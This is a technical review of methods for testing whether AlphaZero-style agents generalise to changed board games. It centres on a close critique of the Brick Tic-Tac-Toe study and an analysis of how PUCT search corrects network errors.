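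A change of encoding can have the same problem. If the pieces get numbers that were absent from training, the input at least contains a sign that something is different. Swapping the numbers for X and O without signalling the change leaves every input looking familiar, although it now describes a different position.

### Between and beyond the training contexts

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) defines testing as interpolation when all the test context values lie within the range of the training values, and as extrapolation when they all lie outside it. For an agent trained on Nim with five and seven heaps, testing on six heaps would be interpolation and testing on nine would be extrapolation.

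With two or more features, there is a case in between. Suppose an agent trains on a 7×7 board with a blocked square and a 9×9 board without one, and is then tested on a 9×9 board with a blocked square. Both features occurred in training, but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and regard it as a test of whether an agent can recombine what it has learned.

These terms apply only when the contexts have an order. Board sizes do, but there is nothing between a version of chess with castling and one without. Even ordering boards by size can be misleading, because an 8×8 board lies between 7×7 and 9×9 but, unlike them, has no central square. A strategy that begins on the central square therefore has no direct equivalent on the 8×8 board.

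An agent trained in a single context can't interpolate at all. The benchmarks that use this set-up mostly change only the appearance of the environment. Kirk and colleagues consider the set-up very demanding and see no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely unseen values correctly without built-in prior knowledge or adaptation during the test. Failure after training on one board is therefore weak evidence against a learning method, though it still shows what that agent can't do.

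All of this concerns zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no further training in the new context, whereas in a few-shot test it may practise there first. Ndir and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot in a world with unfamiliar friction or gravity. In a few-shot test the robot can explore, adjust its gait and try again, while in a zero-shot test it has one chance. The two tests can give different results, because an agent may fail at first and then reach a good level in a tenth of the games that a new agent would need, which means that its old training was useful.

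AlphaZero is a borderline case because its search uses the new rules even though its parameters stay fixed. Results without search therefore measure only how well the trained network handles the change, while results with search also reflect planning under the new rules.

### What "conceptually similar" can mean

Tan and Motani's ideal examination is "structurally different from the practice problems, yet conceptually similar". To apply this to games, researchers need to decide when two games are conceptually similar, and they have no accepted measure of that.

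*Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of the distance between games, cosine and Euclidean, on the 1,059 games in Ludii, a software collection of mostly traditional board games. It describes each game by 499 numbers, for properties such as the number of players, the use of dice and the likelihood of a draw, and computes the distance between every two games on a scale from 0 to 1. Cosine distance compares the proportions among a game's numbers, while Euclidean distance combines the differences in their size. The two measures agree fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.76, but give very different distances for some pairs of games.

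| Pair of games | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Square, a logic puzzle, and Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Tenjiku Shogi and Chex, two complex games with large boards | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The two complex games are much more alike than the puzzle and Rock-Paper-Scissors by cosine distance, but less alike by Euclidean distance. Stephenson and colleagues call the choice of measure highly subjective and say it should depend on the purpose. The word "concept" is also confusing, because *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), which introduced Ludii's list of properties, uses it for anything that different games can have in common, such as dice. A test of generalisation is instead about regularities that an agent can apply in play.

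Combinatorial game theory, which covers games such as Nim, also has several ways to measure the distance between two games. *Mind the gap* (2026) describes one that puts any two different games at distance 1, and another that gives the maximum distance whenever perfect play leads to different outcomes. Under the second measure, a tiny rule change that alters the outcome of perfect play would put the new game at the maximum distance from the old one.

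The designer of a test can't measure conceptual similarity, but can name the regularity that both versions share and the surface feature that changes. In Tan and Motani's game, players try to get four in a row. The shared regularity is that nobody can play on the blocked square or run a line through it, and the changed feature is the square's location. Tan and Motani also designed the game so that the first player can always win, wherever that square is. Naming the shared regularity makes it possible to check the claim of similarity. For example, a designer who moved three-in-a-row tic-tac-toe to a 4×4 board and named "perfect play is a draw" as the shared regularity would be wrong, because the first player can force a win on the larger board.

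### Separating difficulty from transfer

Suppose an agent scores 90% in its training version and 60% in the test version against the same opponent, a gap of 30 points. The experimenter then trains a reference agent from scratch on the test version, with the same method and the same amount of training, and it scores only 65% there. The gap splits into two parts:

90 − 60 = (90 − 65) + (65 − 60) = 25 + 5

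Even an agent trained on the test version falls 25 points short of 90%, so those 25 points reflect the difficulty of the game and only the other 5 reflect poor transfer. The same calculation can show a loss when the gap between training and test scores is zero. If the test version is easier, an agent may score 90% on both versions while a reference agent trained on the test version scores 99%, so the loss is 9 points.

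The reference agent is a substitute for the best possible policy. Samvelyan and colleagues call the shortfall from that policy "regret" and point out that in practice the best policy is unknown, so researchers must approximate it. The approximation can be poor. In their experiments, agents trained only on random environments could significantly outperform specialists trained on the target environment. If the best possible score in the example were 80%, the true loss would be 20 points instead of 5. Training several reference agents and comparing with the best of them is therefore safer.

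In games where the result of perfect play is known for every position, an experimenter can count how many of the agent's moves preserve that result, without a reference agent or an opponent. In Connect Four, where players drop counters into the columns of an upright grid and try to line up four, the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. In Nim, the parity rule determines which player can force a win for any number of heaps.

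Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier and subtracted the score that a random player gets in each version, so that points anyone would collect don't count as skill. They still list the lack of a standard scale of difficulty as a limitation, because it makes the size of a drop in performance hard to interpret.

### Opponents that are stronger on some boards

An opponent's strength can also depend on the environment. Samvelyan and colleagues note that an arena with nowhere to hide may be most challenging against opponents that attack head-on, while winding corridors may be hard against defensive ones. In their made-up example, an agent's regret against one opponent is 0.6 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while against a different opponent it is 0.1 and 0.5. Both opponents average 0.325 over four environments, so they would seem equally difficult everywhere if judged by the averages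 alone.

In board games, the choice of opponent can distort the measured loss of skill in either direction. If the opponent is another network trained on the same board, both players may get worse on the new board and the score may hardly change. If the opponent is a program that relies on search and a general hand-written formula, it may keep its strength, and the same agent then appears to lose far more skill. An experimenter can guard against this by using several kinds of opponent, including one whose strength is known in every test environment. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex on several board sizes and had each pair of agents play 1,024 games, half with each colour. These games gave only relative ratings, so the best agents also played MoHex, an established Hex program. They finished level with it, which put them on a par with perfect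 play.

Time limits can also cause an opponent's strength to vary. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) first gave the chess program Stockfish 10 milliseconds per move, so the depth of its search depended on the computer. Win and draw rates differed between set-ups with different hardware and software. Later experiments instead used a fixed 3,000 search positions per move. Fixing the number of positions also makes sense when the board size changes, since each step of a search may take longer on a larger board.

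### Games that repeat or resemble each other

During tests, AlphaZero usually plays the move its search visited most, without added noise. If the opponent doesn't randomise either, every game from a given starting position is the same, so repeating it adds no information. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that a single run is enough to characterise a match between two deterministic programs. *Seeding for Success* (2025), a study of skill and luck in tabletop games, fixed every source of randomness and confirmed that repeated games played out identically.

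This matters for the margin of error. If p is the share of wins in n independent games without draws, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 60 wins in 100 games, the standard error of the win rate is 4.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the 100 games are 20 different games played five times each, the sample size is 20. The standard error then rises to 11 points, and the interval widens to about 39% to 81%.

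Adding test contexts or using set openings gives more distinct games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), two chess programs started from a list of known openings and played each one from both sides. The two games in each pair are still related, because an opening that strongly favours White tends to give each program one win. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, Stockfish's testing system therefore scores pairs instead of single games, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Michel checked the games and found that results within pairs are indeed correlated. A test scored by pairs needs many fewer games, because the advantage of the opening cancels out instead of counting as noise.

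Even independent games can mislead when there are too few of them. Flick and colleagues had Stockfish play ten first moves for White and ten replies for Black at three strength settings, with 290 games for each combination. The most successful opening changed from one setting to another, but in two cases it led by only one game, and there was no reliable statistical evidence that the differences between openings depended on strength. In simulated studies of this size with realistic differences between openings, the leading opening was truly the best of the ten only about 44% of the time. Advancing the queen's pawn one square had looked like a weak first move, but it was not clearly weaker in new games. An experimenter who tries 48 boards and picks out the worst result faces the same risk and should replay that board with new games.

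Comparing two agents' gaps takes even more data, because each gap is a difference between two scores. With 290 games per agent and board and scores near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points for one score, 4.2 for one agent's gap between two boards, and 5.9 for the difference between two agents' gaps. One agent's gap could appear 10 points larger than the other's by chance.

### Differences between training runs

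Playing a thousand games with one network measures that network accurately but gives little information about the method that produced it. Because training involves randomness, a second run with the same settings gives a different network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average results was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method.

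The variation between training runs can be much larger in tests that differ from training. The best evidence comes from language processing. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) cites earlier work in which networks from repeated runs all scored above 99% on examples like those in training, but in the most variable case ranged from close to 0% to over 90% on a changed test. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found a range of nearly 20% on a changed test between language models that differed in the random seed of their initial training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) attributes such differences to training data that fit several solutions. The seed can then affect how far a network relies on a particular shortcut. Self-play on a single board also doesn't determine how a network should treat other boards, so AlphaZero agents may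 well vary in the same way.

For a claim about a method, the sample size is the number of training runs. If five runs score 40%, 55%, 60%, 85% and 90% on the test boards, the average is 66%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 40% to 92%. Playing more test games per run would hardly narrow this interval. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that modern experiments often require too much computation to repeat enough times for good statistical evidence. Small board games require less computation, so an experimenter can more easily train several agents and test each one on every board.

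## Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a test that moves one blocked square

Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, which Tan and Motani introduced in 2022, is small enough for an experimenter to test an agent on every board in the family. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 7×7 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. One square holds a block (the "brick") that neither player can use. Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero with the block in the centre and then moved it one square diagonally. Playing first against a minimax program, the agent won all 100 games with the block in the centre and lost all 100 with the block moved.

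### The board and the rules

The rows run from A to G and the columns from 1 to 7, so the centre is D4. The map marks the squares that held the block in different parts of the experiment.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | | | |
| B | | | | | | | |
| C | | | c | | | | |
| D | | | b | a | | | |
| E | | | | | T | | |
| F | | | | | | | |
| G | | | | | | | |

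- a: a training square for every AlphaZero agent
- b: an extra training square for the two-square and three-square agents
- c: an extra training square for the three-square agent
- T: the test square

The first player plays O and the second plays X. A player wins by getting four in a row along a row, column or diagonal. If the board fills up before anyone does, X wins, so there are no draws and O has to attack. When O loses 0–100, X may have got four in a row every time or may only have held out until the board was full, and Tan and Motani do not report which.

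An empty 7×7 grid has 88 lines of four squares. A block at D4 removes 16 of them, more than a block anywhere else, while one at E5 removes 11. Both players therefore have slightly more lines available when the block is at E5. Tan and Motani expect this to make the first player's task easier.

### Whether the first player can always win

The test depends on a claim in the paper's appendix that the first player can force a win wherever the blocked square is. If the claim is true, an agent that moves first can lose only by making a mistake.

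The argument uses three pieces in a row with an empty square at each end, which Tan and Motani call an "Unblockable-3". If O holds C3, C4 and C5 while C2 and C6 are empty, O can complete the four at either end, and X can fill only one of them. O reaches such a position in four moves:

1. O plays next to the block, on a square from which three of the four directions are still open. X can obstruct one of them.
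2. O adds a neighbouring piece in another direction. This pair could become an Unblockable-3, so X has to obstruct it too.
3. O places a third piece that forms a pair with each of the first two. X can stop only one of these pairs.
4. O extends the other pair to an Unblockable-3 and wins on the next move.

This recipe does not account for X's threats, which can decide the game. Suppose the block is at D4 and the game begins O C3, X B4, O C4, X C5. If O now plays D3, which pairs with both C3 and C4, X answers at D6. This gives X an Unblockable-3, with B4, C5 and D6 on one diagonal and A3 and E7 empty. O has no three in a row and loses. The example shows that the argument is incomplete, but it does not refute the claim, because O could have used the third move to break up that diagonal.

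In *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row* (2019), Uiterwijk used a computer search to show that the first player wins on a 5×6 board, even if the opponent may also play in a margin up to three squares wide around it. If the blocked square on the 7×7 grid is outside the central nine, a free 5×6 area always remains, so the first player can force a win for 40 of the 49 possible blocked squares.

The nine remaining squares, from C3 to E5, include all three training squares and the test square. Uiterwijk also studied an easier game in which only the first player can win by getting four in a row, and found that the first player wins it on a 4×7 board. A block at E5 leaves a free area of that size in rows A to D, so X can't win there by defence alone and would need threats of its own. A block at D4 leaves no such area. The evidence for these squares is that the minimax program won every game in which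 it moved first, wherever the block was. This makes the claim plausible, though the program's opponents were not perfect players.

### The players

Tan and Motani ran a tournament between a random player, plain MCTS, minimax and AlphaZero. They also timed how long each took to make one move from the starting board.

| Player | Lookahead | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Under 0.001 |
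| MCTS | 1,000 passes with random playouts | 1.88 |
| MCTS | 10,000 passes with random playouts | 18.8 |
| Minimax | Two moves, then a hand-written formula | 0.97 |
| AlphaZero | None, plays the network's most probable move | 0.51 |
| AlphaZero | 100 simulations | 5.99 |
| AlphaZero | 1,000 simulations | 54.87 |

Minimax is the strongest opponent, and Tan and Motani use it as a stand-in for perfect play. Its formula adds up a score for every stretch of four squares. Four O pieces are worth 1.5, three O pieces and an empty square are worth 0.015, and two O pieces are worth about a hundredth of that. X's pieces count negatively and for two-thirds as much, so that the program favours blocking over attacking when it plays X.

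A stretch that contains the block scores nothing because it matches none of the patterns in the formula. The program doesn't have to learn what a block does, because its programmers supplied a rule that applies to any square. A good score for minimax on a new board confirms that their formula is general.

AlphaZero has to learn this from its own games. Its network receives three 7×7 grids of zeros and ones: one for the pieces of the player to move, one for the opponent's pieces and one for the block. In training, it ran 100 simulations per move. It chose its first ten moves at random, with probability proportional to each move's visits in the search, and then always played the most visited move. Each training iteration collected 6,000 new positions, including reflected copies. The main agent trained for 850 iterations, or about 5.1 million positions, over two weeks, always with the block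 at D4.

All the AlphaZero players in the table use this one trained network and differ only in how much they search during the test.

### Results at D4 and E5

Games against minimax are informative only when the agent moves first, because minimax can force a win if it has the first move. When AlphaZero moved second, it lost all 100 games in both versions, even with 1,000 simulations.

| First player, against minimax | Wins out of 100, block at D4 | Wins out of 100, block at E5 |
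|---|---|---|
| MCTS, 1,000 passes | 9 | 9 |
| MCTS, 10,000 passes | 51 | 51 |
| Minimax | 100 | 100 |
| AlphaZero, no search | 100 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, 100 simulations | 100 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, 1,000 simulations | 100 | 0 |
| AlphaZero trained on D3 and D4, 100 simulations | 100 | 100 |
| AlphaZero trained on C3, D3 and D4, 100 simulations | 100 | 100 |

Training had worked very well at D4, where the network beat minimax every time without any search. At E5 the same network lost every game to minimax, even with ten times as much search as in training. AlphaZero still won all its games against the random player at E5, whether it moved first or second, so its play had not collapsed entirely.

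A harder game can't explain the drop either. The agent that trained on D3 and D4 used the same method and won all 100 games at E5, so an AlphaZero agent can beat minimax there. By the calculation in the previous section, the whole gap of 100 percentage points reflects poor transfer.

Tan and Motani's remedy was to add training squares. The program blocked one of these squares, chosen at random, in each training game, and Tan and Motani suggest that this variety let the network learn the block's function instead of treating it as a fixed feature of the board. The two-square and three-square agents both scored 100% at E5, so that test could not show which generalised better.

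### Results on all 49 squares

To tell these agents apart, Tan and Motani placed the block on each of the 49 squares in turn and played ten games per square, 490 in all. The agents again moved first against minimax.

| Training squares | Wins with 100 simulations | Wins with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 139 (28.4%) | 364 (74.3%) |
| D3, D4 | 306 (62.4%) | 415 (84.7%) |
| C3, D3, D4 | 443 (90.4%) | 483 (98.6%) |

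Minimax won all 490 games in the same position. Extra training squares and extra search both helped, but a third training square would have helped the two-square agent more than extra search. The three-square agent won more games with 100 simulations than the two-square agent did with 1,000, and took about a ninth of the time per move.

Tan and Motani conclude that an AlphaZero agent trained on one board "seems to memorize the training environment" and plays well only there. They also conclude that more varied training and more search improve generalisation. The published rules, tables and code support some of these conclusions better than others. Tan and Motani do not raise the six objections below, which are inferences from that material.

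### A block that never moves

With one training square, the grid that encodes the block is the same in every training position: a 1 at D4 and 0 everywhere else. Two rules then fit the training data equally well:

- a block closes its square and every line through it
- D4 is closed, and so is every line through D4.

The general rule and the narrow rule differ only when the blocked square is somewhere other than D4, which never happened in training. No amount of further play with D4 blocked could have favoured one over the other.

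The network's design might have determined which rule it learned, since it has parts suited to each. Its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole board, so whatever they learn about a block at D4 would carry over to E5. Its last layers have separate parameters for each square and can learn that D4 is never worth considering. The search never recommended D4 during training, because that move was always illegal. Moving the block to E5 opens the centre square, D4, and neither an empty D4 nor a block at E5 appeared in training.

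The agent's input showed where the block was, so it had the information it needed at test time, as Irpan and Song advise. But it had no chance to learn what that part of the input meant. Tan and Motani come close to this point when they say that the agent probably lacked enough examples to learn the block's function. The agent had millions of examples with a block, but they lacked variation.

The same thing happens in single-player games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had learned to handle new obstacles from the varied layouts,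 but going right had always led to the coin, so training gave it no reason to learn one goal rather than the other.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. But variation over a narrow range can be too little. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. Tan and Motani's three training squares are all in or next to the centre, so their agents may also have learned a rule that holds mainly near the centre.

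The 0–100 result is therefore to be expected with only one training square. A fairer test of AlphaZero as a learning method would train the agent on at least two squares, as was done for the two-square agent.

### A test position that was probably in the training data

Brick Tic-Tac-Toe is symmetrical, so a position keeps its value when the board is reflected. Tan and Motani used this to speed up training by storing "all 4 reflections" of each game. This could mean the original, the left-right flip, the up-down flip and both flips together, or it could mean reflections in the four mirror lines of a square board. The difference matters little here, because both sets include a reflection that moves a block from C3 to E5.

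A left-right flip moves column 3 to column 5, and an up-down flip moves row C to row E, so together they move C3 to E5. If the three-square agent was trained like the main one, its network was trained on positions with the block at E5, and its 100–0 score there should then be counted with the results from the training environment. Even without stored reflections, E5 would be an odd choice of test for this agent, because the E5 game is the C3 game rotated by 180 degrees.

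The two-square agent does not have this problem. Reflecting D3 gives D5 and, if the program used diagonal mirror lines, C4 and E4, but never E5. Reflecting D4 does not move it. So the agent's 100–0 result is the real evidence of transfer to E5, and it is stronger than it looks because the agent never trained on that board in any orientation.

The overlap between training and test squares hardly changes the results on all 49 squares. Counting the two flips, the three-square agent had trained with the block on seven squares: D4, D3, D5, C3, C5, E3 and E5. Even if it won all 70 games on those, it won at least 373 of the 420 games on the other 42 squares, or 88.8%, compared with 90.4% overall. For the two-square agent, which had trained with the block on three squares, the same calculation gives 60.0% instead of 62.4%. Both agents learned something that applies to blocks in new places.

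### One test square out of 48

The agent trained only at D4 lost all 100 games at E5 with 1,000 simulations. With the same network and the same amount of search, it won 74.3% of its games when tested on all 49 squares, with ten games per square. It lost the other 126 games, which is enough to lose all ten on at most 12 squares, so it won at least once on 37 or more. If Tan and Motani had chosen a different test square, they might well have reported that AlphaZero generalises from a single board.

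Testing only on E5 would also miss the benefit of more search. Raising the number of simulations from 100 to 1,000 adds 225 wins over all squares, but the agent scores 0% on E5 either way. Search evidently corrects the network's mistakes in some positions and not in others, and a single test board can't show how often.

The results at E5 understate the one-square agent's overall performance and overstate that of the two-square agent, which scored 100% at E5 but only 62.4% overall. With 1,000 simulations, training on a second square raised the score over all squares from 74.3% to 84.7%, whereas the E5 results alone suggest that it takes an agent from complete failure to complete success.

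Tan and Motani deserve credit for running the larger test, which few such studies have the resources to run. But their conclusion that the agent is only effective in its training environment fits the E5 result much better than the 74.3%. They also report only totals. Scores for each square would show whether the agent loses mainly when the block is near the centre, where it interferes with the most lines, or mainly when it is far from D4. More losses near the centre would suggest that the game is harder with the block there, while more losses far from D4 would suggest that the agent fails to generalise.

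### Identical scores for MCTS

Plain MCTS uses random playouts, so its results should vary from one set of games to the next. In the published tables, every score that involves MCTS is the same at D4 and E5. Some of these are 100–0 in both versions, which is unremarkable. Five are not:

| First player | Second player | Score at D4 | Score at E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS, 1,000 passes | MCTS, 1,000 passes | 70–30 | 70–30 |
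| MCTS, 1,000 passes | MCTS, 10,000 passes | 15–85 | 15–85 |
| MCTS, 10,000 passes | MCTS, 10,000 passes | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| MCTS, 1,000 passes | Minimax | 9–91 | 9–91 |
| MCTS, 10,000 passes | Minimax | 51–49 | 51–49 |

Suppose the two versions are equally hard, and the first player's true chance of winning in the top row is 70%. Two independent sets of 100 games would then produce the same score about 6% of the time. The chances for the other rows are between 6% and 10%. All five rows would match about once in 600,000 attempts. When the random player played itself, the scores varied as usual, with 60–40 at D4 and 53–47 at E5.

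The match could come from a copying error or from using one set of games for both columns. The paper does not explain it. The problem does not affect AlphaZero's scores, but it removes a useful control. MCTS has no training that could fail to transfer, so comparing its scores on the two boards would have directly tested whether E5 is harder for the first player. Tan and Motani also cite these scores as evidence that MCTS generalises better than AlphaZero. That claim barely depends on them, but the exact MCTS figures for E5 are not reliable.

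The scores of 100–0 and 0–100 may also come from fewer than a hundred different games. On their code page, *Brick Tic Tac Toe Environment and AlphaZero*, Tan and Motani tell users to switch off the random noise during tests. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of alternative rules for chess, describes AlphaZero as "approximately deterministic" when the search settings are fixed. To get varied games, that study drew the first 20 moves of each game at random, favouring moves the search had visited more often.

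In the larger test, the agents won 139, 306, 443, 364, 415 and 483 games. If the ten games on each square had been identical, every total would be a multiple of ten, but none is. So at least some of the games varied, perhaps because a program chose at random between equally good moves. The number of different games behind the 0–100 score at E5 is still unknown, and it could be small.

### One trained network for each agent

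Tan and Motani report no repeated training runs, and their code page has one file of trained parameters for each of the three sets of training squares. Every comparison between the agents is therefore between three individual networks.

The win rates rise with the number of training squares, from 28.4% to 62.4% to 90.4%. If the number of squares made no difference, the three networks would still finish in this order one time in six by chance. The results with 1,000 simulations show the same order, but they come from the same three networks, so they are not independent confirmation. The large differences and the argument about a block that never moves make a real effect likely. Its size is much less certain, because a second network trained only at D4 might have won some or even all games at E5.

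Repeating the training shows how much such results can vary. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning, trained agents 20 times on each of eight tasks. A confidence interval can't be calculated from a single run. With two runs, the 95% interval extended on average about 90% of the mean score to either side, compared with 40% for three runs and 22% for five. More runs narrowed it only slightly on most tasks, so five is a reasonable minimum. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three scores happened to be similar and later ones differed.

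Some properties of AlphaZero recur when it is trained again. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) measured how accurately a simple formula could recover human chess concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity, and a second training run gave similar results. But chess games constantly provide evidence about threats, which pushes every run towards encoding them, whereas games with the block at D4 provide no evidence about E5.

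Each agent was probably run only once because a run took two weeks. Five runs of each would take 30 weeks on one machine. By contrast, in 2025 Tamassia and Böhmer trained ten AlphaZero networks and ran ten tests with each on 8×8 mazes whose openings had moved. They write that changed test environments have received limited attention for AlphaZero, and name Brick Tic-Tac-Toe among the few earlier studies.

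### The same winning moves on both boards

Tan and Motani reason that an agent that had learned how to win with a block on the board, rather than memorising a winning sequence at D4, should also win every game at E5. The test can distinguish the two only if the memorised sequence fails at E5, but they state in their appendix that the first player can win at E5 by playing "the same set of moves" as at D4.

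An agent that ignored the block and replayed its moves from D4 could therefore pass the test, as long as X's replies did not get in the way. A win at E5 does not show that an agent understands the block, which makes the two-square agent's 100–0 result weaker evidence. Its results on the other squares are not weakened, because the block will sometimes be in the path of the usual moves there.

It also makes the main agent's failure harder to interpret as memorisation. Without any search, the network had beaten minimax 100 times at D4, so it knew moves that win there. There are two ways it could still have lost at E5:

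- It played different moves, because the input for the block looked unlike anything in training and disturbed its judgement.
- It played the same moves, and minimax found a better defence, for example by using the centre square, which was no longer blocked.

In the first case the network reacted to the change, but badly, and in the second it failed to react. The published scores fit both cases, but comparing the agent's opening move on the two boards would help to decide between them, because X has not yet played and only the block's position has changed. If the network opens differently at E5, the unfamiliar input must be the cause.

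A stricter version of the test would place the block on a square that the agent normally occupies when it wins at D4. The memorised sequence would then be illegal, and the agent could win only by finding another. If the agent's usual first move is C3, a block at C3 would make replay impossible from the start. Other researchers could run this test with Tan and Motani's released networks and code, without training anything new.

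## What lookahead search repairs when the environment changes

AlphaZero's score on a changed board depends on both what its network learned on the old board and what its search finds on the new one. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, ten times more search raised the one-square agent's win rate across all 49 boards from 28.4% to 74.3%, but its score at E5 stayed at zero. The formula that directs the search can explain both results.

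### How the search divides its simulations

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives a simple example of a repair. The network prefers a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply for the opponent, lowers its estimate of the move and spends more simulations on a safer one. How soon this happens depends on a formula called PUCT, which AlphaZero uses in place of the selection rule of plain MCTS. In each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

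Q(s, a) + C P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) the number of visits to the move.
- C is a constant that sets how much weight the second part gets.

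The second part is a bonus for moves with few visits, as in plain MCTS. But PUCT multiplies this bonus by the policy network's prior, so the search takes much longer to try a move whose prior is wrongly low.

The formula also needs a Q for moves that no simulation has tried. AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw, according to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a study of chess positions that AlphaZero misjudges.

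### A correct move with a prior of 0.001

Suppose a position on the new board has two legal moves. The correct move has a prior of 0.001 because it was a bad move on the old board. The wrong move has a prior of 0.999, and its estimated value stays at 0.8. C is 1, as in Tan and Motani's experiments.

The untried correct move scores 0 + 0.001 × √N, where N is the number of simulations so far. This score is 0.01 after 100 simulations and 0.03 after 1,000. The wrong move's bonus soon becomes negligible, so the search first visits the correct move when 0.001 × √N reaches 0.8, after about 640,000 simulations.

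The wait depends on the square of the prior:

| Prior of the correct move | Simulations before its first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 80 |
| 0.05 | About 290 |
| 0.03 | About 770 |
| 0.01 | About 6,600 |
| 0.001 | About 640,000 |

A search of 100 simulations tries the correct move only if its prior is above roughly 9%, and a search of 1,000 only if it is above roughly 2.6%. The larger search can therefore try correct moves with priors between those two figures, which may cover a great many positions. It still won't try a correct move with a prior of 0.1%.

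The search can also recover by discovering that the wrong move loses. Suppose the first n simulations through that move average 0.8, then the search finds a winning reply for the opponent and every later simulation returns −1. After another 0.8n simulations, the average has dropped to zero and the search switches to the other move. But AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, and the wrong move already has 1.8n. In a search of 1,000 simulations, the correct move can overtake it only if the search finds the winning reply within about the first 280. A reply that takes 500 simulations to find would be too late in that search, but early enough in a search of 10,000.

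Once the search has visited the correct move, how soon it returns depends on the value network's evaluation of the resulting position. If that value is 0.9, the move immediately ranks first. If it is 0, the move's bonus has halved and the second visit comes only after about 2.6 million simulations.

These figures depend on conventions that differ between programs. In the published AlphaZero, C grows slowly during the search, which shortens the wait for a first visit. The value assigned to untried moves matters even more. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) counts them as losses, which would delay the first visit to about 3.2 million simulations with C still at 1. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives them the average value of the moves already tried, which would bring the first visit forward to about 1,000. Two AlphaZero programs with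 the same network and the same number of simulations can therefore get different scores on a changed board, so papers that report such scores should also state these settings.

### Chess positions that the network gets wrong

Chess puzzles show how often search corrects a network's mistakes. They use the standard rules but unusual positions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela Chess Zero's network prefers a wrong move, and ran the program with increasing amounts of search.

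| Positions searched | Puzzles with the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Search works so well here because the network is only slightly wrong. Its median prior for the correct move is 16%, so the search tries that move early. The value network then usually rates the position as winning. Its average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the correct move to 75.6% after it. In a separate run with the search settings used in training, the program still failed to solve 49 of the puzzles, and in most of those the value network rated the position after the correct move as losing.

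The selection of puzzles also favours search. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles whose solution an earlier layer of the network had found, and in which the network gave every later move of the solution a probability above 50%. But when the rules change, the network may be wrong at every move.

An error in the value network can mislead even a much larger search. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tested Leela on a famous puzzle with a forced checkmate in 15 moves. The winning first move had a prior of 7.4% and the most searched wrong move had 15.8%, so neither was neglected at the start. After 60 million positions, the wrong move had received 92.5% of the search and the winning move 7.4%, or about 4.4 million positions. The solution gives up a piece when the player is already behind, and its benefit appears only when the search reaches the checkmate. When the researchers played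 the first move for Leela, it found the rest after searching 5.5 million positions. Stockfish's alpha-beta search found the checkmate from the puzzle's starting position in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero with a million simulations per position on two small sets of puzzles chosen because they are hard for chess programs. It solved 11.76% of the first set and 3.64% of the second. They then trained another AlphaZero agent that could start its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without being shown the solutions, and it solved 76.47% of the first set and 96.23% of the second. These are scores on training positions, so they don't measure generalisation. They show that AlphaZero can learn to solve most of these puzzles, and that a million simulations made up for little of the missing training experience.

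### Mazes whose openings have moved

Tamassia and Böhmer tested whether a better search could make up for an outdated network. Their mazes are 8×8 grids crossed by two horizontal walls, each with an opening on the left or the right. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-right one. They trained networks on a maze with the openings at left then right, or at right then left, and tested each network on the other three arrangements. The reward for reaching the goal shrinks by 5% with every step, so the shortest conceivable route, 14 steps, scores about 0.49. An agent that hasn't arrived after 100 steps scores 0.

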